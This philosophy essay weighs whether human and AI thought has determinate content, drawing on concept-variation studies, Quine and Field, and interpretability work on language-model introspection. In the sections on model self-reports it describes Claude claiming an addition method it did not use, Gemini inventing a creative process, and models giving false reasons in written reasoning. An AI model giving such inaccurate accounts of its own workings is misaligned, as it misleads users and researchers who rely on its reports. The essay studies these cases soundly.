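These cases don't show how often people overlook gaps in their everyday concepts. Psychologists have mostly studied the related question of whether people notice that others use a word differently. *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication* (Duan and Lupyan, 2023) describes an earlier study of the American government survey question "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" About half of the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled. Twenty-three per cent had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54 per cent had counted a cigarette after a single puff. They also differed over whether clove or marijuana cigarettes count. For the 37 concepts in that study, only 51 per cent of respondents endorsed the most popular interpretation.

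Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, reported that people are unaware that others don't always share their concepts. To estimate how many different concepts people have, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them an animal or an American politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw 36 pairs of other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, and chose the one in each pair that was more like a finch. Each pair appeared twice, and participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

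People gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The psychologists then used a statistical model to group participants who answered alike. The model is weighted towards few groups, but adds another when the answers differ by more than people's own inconsistency would explain. With about 100 people for each word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

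Participants were largely unaware of this variety. They tended to expect about two thirds of the others to agree with an answer, whether hardly any or 80 per cent actually did. Their guesses rose only when agreement was nearly universal.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The model found between 6 and 11 groups for each animal. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues admit that this disagreement could be about what "graceful" means.

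The two experiments may not have counted concepts. Two people can disagree about whether a seal is more like a penguin or a whale but apply the word "seal" to the same animals. Duan and Lupyan found that some of the variation reflects a general habit of comparison. In one of their experiments, they analysed the answers of 80 people who compared both animals and manufactured objects. Participants decided, for example, whether a train is more like a motorcycle, which is the same kind of thing, or a platform, which goes with trains. Those who preferred the same kind of thing for animals also tended to prefer it for objects, with a modest correlation of 0.33. If someone sorts everything this way, we needn't suppose she has an unusual concept of each animal.

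### Differences between people and gaps within one person

Even if Ruth and her husband have different concepts of a seal, each concept might be definite. The experiment would then show that they misjudge each other's meanings, not that either concept is indeterminate. Similarly, one smoker's concept of smoking a cigarette might definitely include a single puff, while another's definitely excludes it.

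To find indeterminacy within one person, it is better to look at cases where people disagree with themselves. In the 1970s the American psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked people on two occasions whether various things belonged to various categories. People disagreed with one another about the less typical examples, and they tended to change their own answers about the same ones. Somebody might say one day that bookends are furniture and deny it later. Perhaps nothing about her concept of furniture settled the question, and she made a new decision each time.

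She might also have changed her mind or answered carelessly. Either could also explain the 12 per cent of cases in which Marti and colleagues' participants contradicted themselves, which the model treats as noise. Consistent answers do not prove that a concept is settled either, because participants saw both versions of each question in one session and may have remembered their first answer.

The survey about smoking suggests a simpler test. Psychologists could first ask people whether they were sure they understood the question, and then ask whether a single puff counts. Many would probably say they were sure, then find they had to decide whether the puff counted. If so, their first thought about having smoked 100 cigarettes would have seemed definite without settling which cigarettes to count.

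### Overestimating what we know about words

There is some direct evidence that people overrate their grasp of meanings. In *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, Kominsky and Keil (2014) studied what people know about words with similar meanings. Someone may feel sure she knows how a ferret differs from a weasel, but be able to say very little when asked. They call this the misplaced meaning effect, because people underestimate how much they depend on outside sources to fix exactly what a word refers to. Across four studies, both children and adults showed the effect, and young children showed it more strongly. Adults were well calibrated on a different language task, so they don't overrate themselves at everything.

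Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had found a similar effect for explanations in 2002, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to rate their understanding on a scale of 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
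3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing how it worked, and read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People thought they understood the mechanisms less well after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, also found this illusion in three preregistered studies with a total of 607 participants, so the effect seems robust.

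Psychologists disagree about what causes it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. The question "How does this work?" can cause this confusion, since someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press. On this account, people may have judged their understanding correctly at first but answered an easier question than the psychologists meant. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's confidence about unrelated things. Failing to explain a zipper may therefore make people less confident in their knowledge generally, as well as showing them what they don't know about zippers.

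Other people's knowledge can also make us feel knowledgeable. *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* describes experiments in which participants read about unfamiliar natural phenomena without any explanation. They said they understood a phenomenon better if they heard that scientists understood it, but not if the scientists were keeping their explanation secret.

But not knowing much about something doesn't by itself make a person's thoughts about it indeterminate. Someone who can't tell a ferret from a weasel, or an elm from a beech, may still think about ferrets or elms. And nobody needs to know how a zipper works to think that his zipper is stuck. If anything, relying on experts can make a thought more determinate than the thinker could have made it alone.

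These experiments are more useful as a clue to why thoughts seem determinate. If people judge that they understand a zipper because they can use one, Ruth may also be answering an easier question when she judges that her thought has exactly one content because she can easily say what it is about. This is a guess, since none of the experiments asked people about the contents of their thoughts.

### Was Newton wrong about his own thought?

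If Field is right about "mass", many of Newton's thoughts had indeterminate content, and there is no sign that he ever suspected it. The woman with the bracelet is in the same position. So a thought can seem definite to the person thinking it even when nothing settles which of two interpretations is correct.

A defender of introspection might deny that Newton made any mistake, because his thoughts about mass may have seemed definite only in comparison with thoughts about volume or speed, and he may have had no impression either way about two quantities he had never heard of. This is a reasonable account of what Newton could tell by introspection, but it weakens the defender's case against Quine, because Ruth also has no impression about rabbit stages until somebody mentions them.

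She could object to the comparison because Newton lacked the concepts of proper and relativistic mass, whereas she can learn what a rabbit stage is in a minute and then feel sure that she meant a rabbit. But two physicists who had used the word "mass" in the same way for years could have learned about relativity in 1905 and felt equally sure of different answers, one that he had always meant proper mass and the other that he had always meant relativistic mass.

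It doesn't follow that introspection is usually wrong about determinacy. Historians remember "mass" because it turned out to be a problem, just as Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken. People have had plenty of occasions to draw most of the distinctions that matter in daily life, such as the one between rabbits and foxes.

### Do local gaps support global indeterminacy?

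Unnoticed indeterminacy in "mass" is quite different from indeterminacy in every word, so the first is not a reason to suspect the second.

| | A local gap, as in "mass" | Global indeterminacy of reference, as in "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rival interpretations disagree about which sentences are true? | Yes, about momentum for example | No, the rest of the language changes to compensate |
| How do we find out about it? | Somebody makes a discovery or meets a new case | A philosopher produces a general argument |
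| Can speakers remove it? | Yes, by introducing separate words | No, the new words have rival interpretations too |

So a long list of words like "mass" would remove only one objection to Quine, that we would notice if our thoughts were indeterminate. It would not show that "rabbit" is indeterminate between rabbits and rabbit stages. Millikan thinks that indeterminacy arising from our biology is local, so she can accept every case in this section and still reject Quine's view.

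Local cases also escape an objection that works quite well against Quine's examples. In *Determinacy of Translation*, McGinn says that a speaker could in principle mean rabbit by "rabbit" at one moment and undetached rabbit part at the next, but that we would need some special reason to take that possibility seriously. He thinks we may likewise assume that other people, who are much like us, mean what we do. But proper mass and relativistic mass are both legitimate quantities, and we can't work out which one Newton meant by assuming he was like other people.

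McGinn also objects that Quine's considerations cover only some words and can't be extended to words for colours, numbers or morality. At most, he says, Quine has shown the "indeterminacy of some translation". That may be a fair criticism of the rabbit example, but the permutation argument applies to any name or predicate. Williams thinks that even these general arguments depend on a particular theory of content, on which words have the meanings that the best overall interpretation assigns them. If so, someone with a different theory can reject those arguments and still accept Field's conclusion about "mass".

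One could go further and argue that local cases count against global indeterminacy:

1. To describe the gap in Newton's word, Field has to name the two quantities that it didn't choose between.
2. He can do this only if "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" refer determinately.
3. So if we can identify any local gap, some words are determinate.

Quine would reject the claim that Field's words must refer determinately. He argued in the late 1960s that, just as we can say where something is only relative to a system of coordinates, we can say what a word refers to only relative to a background language, whose words we take at face value. Relative to the language of modern physics, Newton's word was indeterminate between two quantities.

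Field preferred not to make reference relative to a language. In 1974 he suggested that his own account could be extended to Quine's examples, so that "gavagai" would partially refer to rabbits and partially to rabbit stages. The worry is that he states this using the English words "rabbits" and "rabbit stages", which would be indeterminate too.

A mathematical example that Field later discussed shows why this worry isn't fatal. Mathematicians introduce the number *i* as a square root of −1. But −*i* is also a square root of −1, and if we exchanged the two throughout mathematics, turning 3 + 2*i* into 3 − 2*i* and so on, every sum and product would still be correct. Nothing seems to settle which of the two roots "*i*" refers to. We can see this, and can truly say that *i* and −*i* are different numbers, without having a name that determinately refers to either.

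To describe a gap, we only need words that mark a difference, and a permuted interpretation preserves differences. So Field can explain what was unsettled about "mass" even if his own words have more than one correct interpretation. Local gaps therefore neither refute nor support Quine. Physicists could close their gap by using one term for proper mass and another for relativistic mass, but Ruth can't exclude Quine's rival interpretation by adding that she means a rabbit and not a rabbit stage.

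## What language models' reports about themselves show

Sceptics about felt determinacy suppose that people could sincerely report definite thoughts without having access to any. This is hard to test on people, because nobody can record a person's thought separately from their report of it. But researchers can record every number a language model computes while it answers a question. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Companies usually train it further to answer questions, which it does by predicting one word or piece after another.

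This makes models useful for answering the narrow question of whether a system can confidently report definite thoughts when its reports don't come from access to those thoughts.

### How a model explained a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the American company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It works in roughly this way:

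1. One calculation uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92.
2. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that the sum ends in 5.
3. The model combines the two results to get 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The part about 6 and 9 is close to what the researchers found, but the model had made a rough estimate instead of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

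The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model, and it gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They tested some of their conclusions by altering the original model. For example, they replaced its internal pattern for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, and its predicted date changed from 1995 to 1998. So their account of the addition is probably right, at least in outline.

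The model's reply may have been a justification of its answer rather than an account of how it reached it. Someone who asks how you got 95 may only want to see that 95 is correct, and the school method shows this. Some of the explanations in the experiment with swapped photographs may also have been justifications. But the model's reply, in the first person and the past tense, described a step that apparently never happened.

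Some false reports are obvious without any tracing. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini's description included jotting down phrases, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and reading the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading anything aloud. They think Gemini was imitating the way human writers describe their work.

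These cases suggest that a system that has learned to talk from human reports will probably describe definite thoughts whether or not it has them, so its fluent descriptions are weak evidence that it does. Dennett thought we should take his robot's confident statements about its own states seriously, but we would have less reason to if it had learned to make them by copying ours.

But the reports about the sum and the poem are mainly about how something happened, like the shoppers' explanations of why they chose a pair of stockings. The model was right about which numbers it was adding.

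### What counts as introspection in a model?

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helps to cause the report. The story about the elephants fails this test, but they think a report by Gemini about its own temperature passes. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and Gemini could sometimes judge correctly whether its temperature was high or low by considering how predictable its writing was.

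Anyone else could have read the same writing and reached the same conclusion. Critics of this broad definition think introspection should give a system an advantage over outsiders. But Carruthers holds that people, too, often learn their attitudes by interpreting evidence such as their own words. If he is right, a definition that excludes Gemini's judgement would also exclude much of what we call introspection in people.

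Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. The report must be accurate and depend on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. The model must also have registered the state internally as its own, rather than merely being inclined to say a certain word. Lindsey admits that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

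### Planting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment gave him some control over what there was to report:

1. He asked a model to "Tell me about bread", for example, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it replied.
2. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern associated with bread.
3. He told the model that he might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.
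4. On some trials he added the pattern to its activations while it dealt with this question.

He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when he added the pattern at the best strength and stage of processing. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's publicly released models gave a false alarm. Models that hadn't been further trained to answer questions gave many false alarms and showed no overall ability to do the task.

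In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", a model replied that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

Lindsey also ran an experiment that resembles choice blindness. He asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he had also added the pattern for bread to its activations from before the reply, it was more likely to claim the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and changing that state misled it.

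Lindsey also tried random patterns, which he hadn't derived from any concept. They had to be stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for these and other patterns without an obvious meaning included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey suspects that it made them up. These answers are the closest his experiments come to a definite report of something with no definite content, but nobody knows what such patterns represent, if anything.

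### Detecting something without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download, Qwen and Llama. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54 per cent of its coherent replies, depending on where in the model they added the pattern, but identified the right concept in at most 14 per cent. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

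When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened, but then guess what it was. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people's reports about themselves.

Even the detection is less impressive than it sounds. In conditions where Qwen detected injected thoughts fairly well, the injections also led it to report feeling as though it had hands in 29 per cent of trials, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16 per cent. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than this, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain the detection.

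In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a smaller version of Qwen almost always denied that they had injected a concept, although signs of detection appeared in its earlier stages of processing. After they gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, it reported 39.9 per cent of injections, up from 0.3 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried some information about which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that injecting a concept makes it more likely to appear in the answer, whether or not the model has recognised it.

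Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect. An injection makes a model's internal state unusual, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would still pass Lindsey's test. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the wording of the prompt, without altering its activations directly. Four models often reported these as injections, even after being told to distinguish the two. They add that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity got too large, and that it would often be right, though few people would call it introspection.

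A newer study, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), tries to address this criticism by comparing an injection with a different disturbance of equal impact. A model trained to detect injections detected unfamiliar ones almost perfectly. This shows that the measure works and that models can learn the skill, but not that they have it without training.

### Finding the word before the model gives it

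In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found better evidence that some reports depend on what they describe. For each word or word fragment a model can produce, they calculated the internal pattern that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They could then look for these patterns while the model was doing something else.

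In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was present in the model just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers also divided the model's representation of a concept into a part made up of such patterns and everything else. The first part accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. But when they swapped that part alone for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest. So a small part of what the model represents seems to be available for it to report.

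Some wrong answers may also come from the model's internal state. When the researchers made the model begin its reply by claiming to have detected an injected thought, it was most likely to name an elephant, though nobody had injected one. The pattern for "elephant" was already present while the model was processing the question, so the wrong answer may have come from that pattern.

This makes it harder to dismiss everything that models report about themselves. A model may have learned to talk about thoughts by imitating people and still sometimes use that vocabulary to report what is going on inside it. Researchers can't tell from a report's fluency whether the model is doing this, so they have to intervene in the model to find out.

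### Do people learn to report their thoughts in the same way?

Children also learn from other people how to talk about their thoughts, so people may sometimes do what Claude did and report the method they were taught instead of the one they used. A man who has done sums in his head for forty years may say he carried the 1, as his teacher taught him to describe addition, when in fact he made an estimate and corrected it.

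But the models don't show that people generally do this. The models had an enormous number of human reports to imitate, whereas somebody must have produced the first reports without any to copy. Imitation also poorly explains why Hurlburt's volunteers reported wordless thoughts that they had believed were impossible.

The experiments with injected concepts suggest another possibility, that people correctly detect that they are thinking something and then fill in what it is. This might happen with the general feeling of understanding, which people can have even when a sentence makes no sense. It is less likely when Ruth is looking at a rabbit and saying "rabbit" to herself, since she has much more evidence of what she is thinking than Qwen had when it guessed "apple". Only experiments on people can show whether they ever fill in their current thoughts like this.

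### Who decides what the model was representing?

Lindsey could mark "bread" as the right answer because he had already decided that the pattern he injected represented bread. The grading instructions in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also accept a closely related concept as correct. But Lindsey acknowledges that his patterns may have other meanings for the model. He recorded them when the model was about to discuss the concept, so they might represent a plan to talk about bread rather than bread itself.

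Researchers can test some alternatives of this kind. Suppose they make a pattern from the request "Tell me about rabbits" and label it "rabbit":

| Rival label | A test that might exclude it |
|---|---|
| The English word "rabbit" | See whether the pattern appears when the model reads about rabbits in French |
| A plan to talk about rabbits | See whether the pattern appears when the model reads about rabbits but has to discuss something else |
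| Rabbit stage | None, since the model never reads about a rabbit without also reading about its stages |

The first test is realistic, because Anthropic found that Claude uses some of the same internal patterns for smallness in English, French and Chinese. Such tests can also lead researchers to revise a label. The pattern for adding 6 and 9 turned out to be active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a journal reference where the model was working out the year from the volume number.

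Gurnee and colleagues' method can also describe what the model represents only by listing words, so it cannot show that a content is unsettled, much as Hurlburt's codebook had no category for unsettled thoughts. When a model silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the list included "forty" but also 39, 41 and 43. The model may have been unsure which number was right, but that would not mean there was no fact about which number it represented.

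A list of words also leaves out how they fit together. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even when we know which, we still have to find out whether it is one of the system's goals or only something it is supposing. Chalmers compares the task with David Lewis's version of radical interpretation, in which we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means.

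Researchers come much closer to having all those facts about a model than about a person, and they have far more evidence than Quine's linguist had. But Quine thought that even a complete physical description would leave rival interpretations open, and these experiments don't test whether he was right. If one of his followers relabelled the pattern "rabbit stage" and also translated the model's answer "rabbit" as "rabbit stage", Lindsey's experiment would have the same successes and failures.

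## Whether human and AI content may be held to different standards

If rival labels fit a model's internal patterns equally well, a critic of AI might conclude that the patterns don't represent anything. The same critic probably believes that Ruth is thinking about a rabbit, although a rival interpretation fits everything she says and does too. The critic's reasoning about the model goes like this:

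1. A state has content only if exactly one interpretation of it is correct.
2. Several interpretations fit everything about the model equally well, so no single one is correct.
3. So the model's states have no content.

If several interpretations also fit everything about Ruth, the same reasoning shows that her thoughts have no content either, and the critic is applying a double standard. He can avoid this by finding a fact about Ruth that fits only one interpretation and has no counterpart in the model. Whether there is such a fact depends on what, if anything, makes human thought determinate.

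| If human thought is | Indeterminacy can disqualify | What we would need to find out about an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate because of consciousness | Any AI that isn't conscious | Whether it has the right kind of experience |
| Determinate because of other facts, such as causal links or functions | Any AI without those links or functions | Whether it has them, for each content in question |
| Not determinate between Quine's rival interpretations | Both people and AI, or neither | Whether it meets the lower standard that people meet |
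| Determinate only in places | Particular contents, in people or AI | How many interpretations remain open, and where |

### If consciousness makes thought determinate

If Graham, Horgan and Tienson are right that only experience rules out the rival interpretations, nothing would rule them out for an AI without experience, so the critic could fairly treat it differently from a human. But the critic would still have to know that the AI had no experience, and there is no agreed test for that. Graham, Horgan and Tienson also mean the experience of thinking in particular, so on their view a machine that could feel pain might still have no determinate thoughts. Pautz would set a different condition, because he thinks that sensory experience and the way mental states function are enough.

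Even then, the critic would have shown only that the model lacks determinate thoughts of its own. Its words could still get their meanings from the people who wrote its training text, and those meanings could be as determinate as a road sign's.

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not give a model meanings of its own either. He imagines someone copying hieroglyphs. The copyist may be conscious and have a definite purpose, but neither gives the symbols a meaning for him that could be correct or incorrect. Krzanowski thinks a conscious language model could be in the same position, because it would produce probable words without committing itself to their truth. His argument is about what makes a state correct or incorrect, and doesn't rely on determinacy.

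The example shows that someone can be conscious while handling symbols and still not understand them. Horgan and Tienson never claimed otherwise, and the copyist presumably lacks the experience they associate with understanding. He also has many other thoughts that can be correct or incorrect, such as the thought that the next symbol looks like an owl. So the example doesn't show that a conscious being could lack meaningful thoughts altogether. A conscious model might have some too, even if they weren't about what its words are about.

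### If something else makes thought determinate

Chalmers says that most theories of content rely on one or both of two principles about what a state represents. The first is that this depends on the information the state carries, which is roughly what it correlates with. The second is that it depends on how the system uses the state. Neither principle refers to consciousness, and both can be applied to a brain or a computer.

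He describes a network that researchers trained to play the board game Othello. They could tell from its internal activity which squares held black pieces and which held white, so the activity carried information about the board. When they changed the activity for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece there, which showed that it also used the information.

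Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. When they strengthened it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But other bridges can also activate the pattern. Perhaps it represents the Golden Gate Bridge and the model sometimes makes mistakes, or perhaps it represents bridges of a certain kind. Dennett asked the same question about Fodor's thought "horse", which a cow can cause. A critic who thinks this ambiguity shows that Claude's pattern has no determinate content needs to explain why it doesn't show the same about Fodor's thought.

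On theories like these, an AI can qualify for some contents but not others. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) proposes a test for whether a system has representations that it can manipulate according to their content. The test uses cases where the content of a sentence and the statistics of the training text favor different answers, and checks which the system follows. For example, "A and B" means the same as "B and A", so a system that reasons about content shouldn't change its verdict when we swap them, even if one order is much more common. The paper cites research from 2024 in which language models were too sensitive to such changes, but it doesn't claim to prove that models lack representations of this kind.

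This is a sensible test, although results from 2024 may not hold for newer models. People sometimes fail such tests too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer two, without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that an isolated failure doesn't show that a system lacks an ability. We don't conclude that people who give this answer have no thoughts about Noah. Failing such tests nearly all the time would be stronger evidence that a system lacks the ability.

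But we can't use the test to find out whether a system's content is determinate in Quine's sense, because a system that followed the content perfectly would also do so on the rabbit-stage interpretation. Anyone who thinks that causal links or functions exclude rabbit stages in Ruth's case has to explain how, and then see whether the same explanation works for the AI.

### If determinacy is an illusion, or holds only in places

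If nothing selects one interpretation of Ruth's thought, we can't cite indeterminacy to deny that a model has content while granting that she does. We could either give up the demand for exactly one correct interpretation and allow that both have content of a modest sort, or keep the demand and conclude that neither has any.

Chalmers's notion of generalized propositional attitudes would suit the modest option, though he introduced it to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds. These attitudes include any state that represents things as being a certain way or aims to make them so. Even a thermostat may have them, since it can represent a room as being at 60 degrees and aim to bring it to 70. One can accept this without thinking that the thermostat has beliefs like ours.

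The modest option also has the practical advantage of keeping beliefs distinct from goals. Chalmers points out that an AI that believes banks often refuse loans to some group of people is very different from one that has this as a goal. If we said that neither people nor machines have any content, we would lose this distinction, and we would need a similar one to predict what the AI will do. A permuted interpretation preserves it, because changing what "loan" refers to doesn't turn a belief into a goal. So we can keep much of what makes talk of content useful without first answering Quine's argument.

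If only some human thoughts are determinate, the comparison with AI is a matter of degree, and human thoughts won't always be more determinate. Nothing seems to have settled whether Newton's thoughts about mass concerned proper mass or relativistic mass, whereas a model trained on modern physics books has at least learned to use the two terms differently. But a model may also answer the same question differently when it is worded differently. Chalmers suggests treating such cases like those of people who are in between believing something and not believing it, as the woman who kept changing her mind about bookends perhaps was.

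We can also easily mistake our own ignorance for indeterminacy. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) describes research in which GPT-4 labelled the artificial neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 tentatively linked one neuron to truth, skin or sun. Perhaps nothing settles what that neuron represents. But Cappelen and Dever think that AI systems could have alien contents, which no human language has words for. If so, the neuron might represent something quite definite that English can only approximate with this odd list. It might also represent nothing, since researchers can find something that activates a neuron without showing that the neuron stands for it.

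### What does a chatbot mean by "bat"?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and beliefs, and that language models have neither. As stated, the argument rests on communicative intentions, so it could succeed whether or not human thought is determinate.

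Their example is a woman called Sita, who sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most of us would say that Sita has said something false. Her intention therefore helped determine what she said, although her listeners would naturally have understood her differently.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is "no fact of the matter" about what "bat" means here. We assume it means the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. They compare this to finding an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence, which we can read even though the ant wasn't saying anything.

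The intentions they require are simple. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and she intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her animal concept explains why she speaks. Researchers could look for something similar in a chatbot. An experiment like the one with soccer and rugby might show whether a chatbot wrote "bat" because of a pattern related to flying animals or one related to cricket.

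Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that a model could have two such patterns, because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. A model does start with the same numbers for both, but it then adjusts them based on the other words in the sentence, so the numbers for the two kinds of bat can end up quite different.

They also say that since training rewards a model only for predicting the next piece of text, any intentions it had would be about predicting text. That doesn't follow, because a state can help to achieve one thing by representing another. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to leave descendants, but this doesn't mean that a frog's signals are all about descendants.

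Their most general reply is that any set of such numbers has infinitely many possible interpretations, so finding a pattern wouldn't show that the pattern was about animals. Similarly, they argue that an electrical circuit can follow the logical rules for "and", with on and off in place of true and false, so a model could follow those rules without meaning *and*.

At this point Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument does rely on indeterminacy, and it comes close to a double standard. The activity of Sita's neurons also has many possible interpretations. They say that her inner states represent things by corresponding to them systematically, but whatever corresponds to bats also corresponds to bat stages. They don't explain what excludes bat stages in her case.

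The paper could answer that it doesn't need to exclude interpretations such as rabbit stages. It treats what a sentence says as the set of possible circumstances in which the sentence is true, although it adds that its argument doesn't depend on this. Ruth's sentence about the rabbit is true in almost the same circumstances whether it concerns rabbits or rabbit stages, so she can say something fairly definite even if Quine is right about what her words refer to.

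They also give an example suggesting that a model can't do even this. Imagine that the people who wrote its training text had spoken English\*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and that the statistical patterns in the text had been the same. The model would be exactly the same. But a child raised among those people would differ from an English child, because she would have heard the sentences in different circumstances. This would be a relevant difference between people and models trained only on text, and it has nothing to do with consciousness.

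But a model could be the same on the inside and still mean something else, as someone on Twin Earth could be just like Jones inside and be thinking about schmorses. A model trained on English\* might mean whatever speakers of English\* mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an argument of this kind by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence on a website can still refer to Peano, because the person who wrote the sentence did. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can inherit reference in the same way.

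Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the reader must intend to go on using the name as the writer did. A reader who decided that "Peano" would be a nice name for her pet aardvark would no longer be referring to the mathematician. So the dispute is again about whether models have intentions. If indeterminacy alone counted against models having them, it would count against people having them too. The English\* example is also weaker against models that learn from pictures as well as text, since photographs of bats would look different from photographs of whatever "bat" meant in English\*.

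### Trusting people's reports and discounting a model's

A second double standard concerns evidence. People normally believe Ruth if she says that she is thinking about a rabbit, but many discount the same statement from a model, on the grounds that the model learned to talk this way from human writing. Someone can apply this double standard without applying the first. A philosopher might set exactly the same conditions for content in people and machines, yet accept every self-report from a person and none from a model.

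Grzankowski and colleagues examine arguments that explain away a model's behaviour by describing how the model came about. They say that such an argument works only if its explanation competes with one based on mental states and is the better of the two. They accept that such an argument plausibly works for reports of experience. If a model was trained on millions of descriptions of pain, we can explain why it produces another without supposing that it feels anything.

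A model may have to learn to add in order to predict what comes after "2 + 2 =", so the fact that it was trained to predict text doesn't show that it isn't adding. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that we can explain what people do in terms of nerve cells without concluding that they have no beliefs. Anyone who thinks a low-level explanation rules out beliefs in a machine needs to say why it doesn't rule them out in people.

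We have reason to discount a report if its origin would probably have produced it whether or not it was true. This applies to Claude's claim to have carried the 1, because people's explanations of sums in its training data would have led it to say so anyway. Its report that it was thinking of soccer is more credible, even though that ability also came from training, because changing the internal pattern changed the report. Chalmers mentions research from 2023 which found that models often give false reasons for their answers when they write out their reasoning. But shoppers also gave false reasons for choosing stockings, and we should treat such errors the same way in people and machines.

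We do have one reason to trust people's reports of pain somewhat more than a model's. Ruth can reason that if her own complaints of toothache come from toothaches, her husband's probably do too, because he has teeth and nerves like hers and behaves much as she does. She can't extend this reasoning so easily to a model that learned to produce complaints from text. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have more evidence about another person than about a chatbot, although they doubt that having a body matters in itself.

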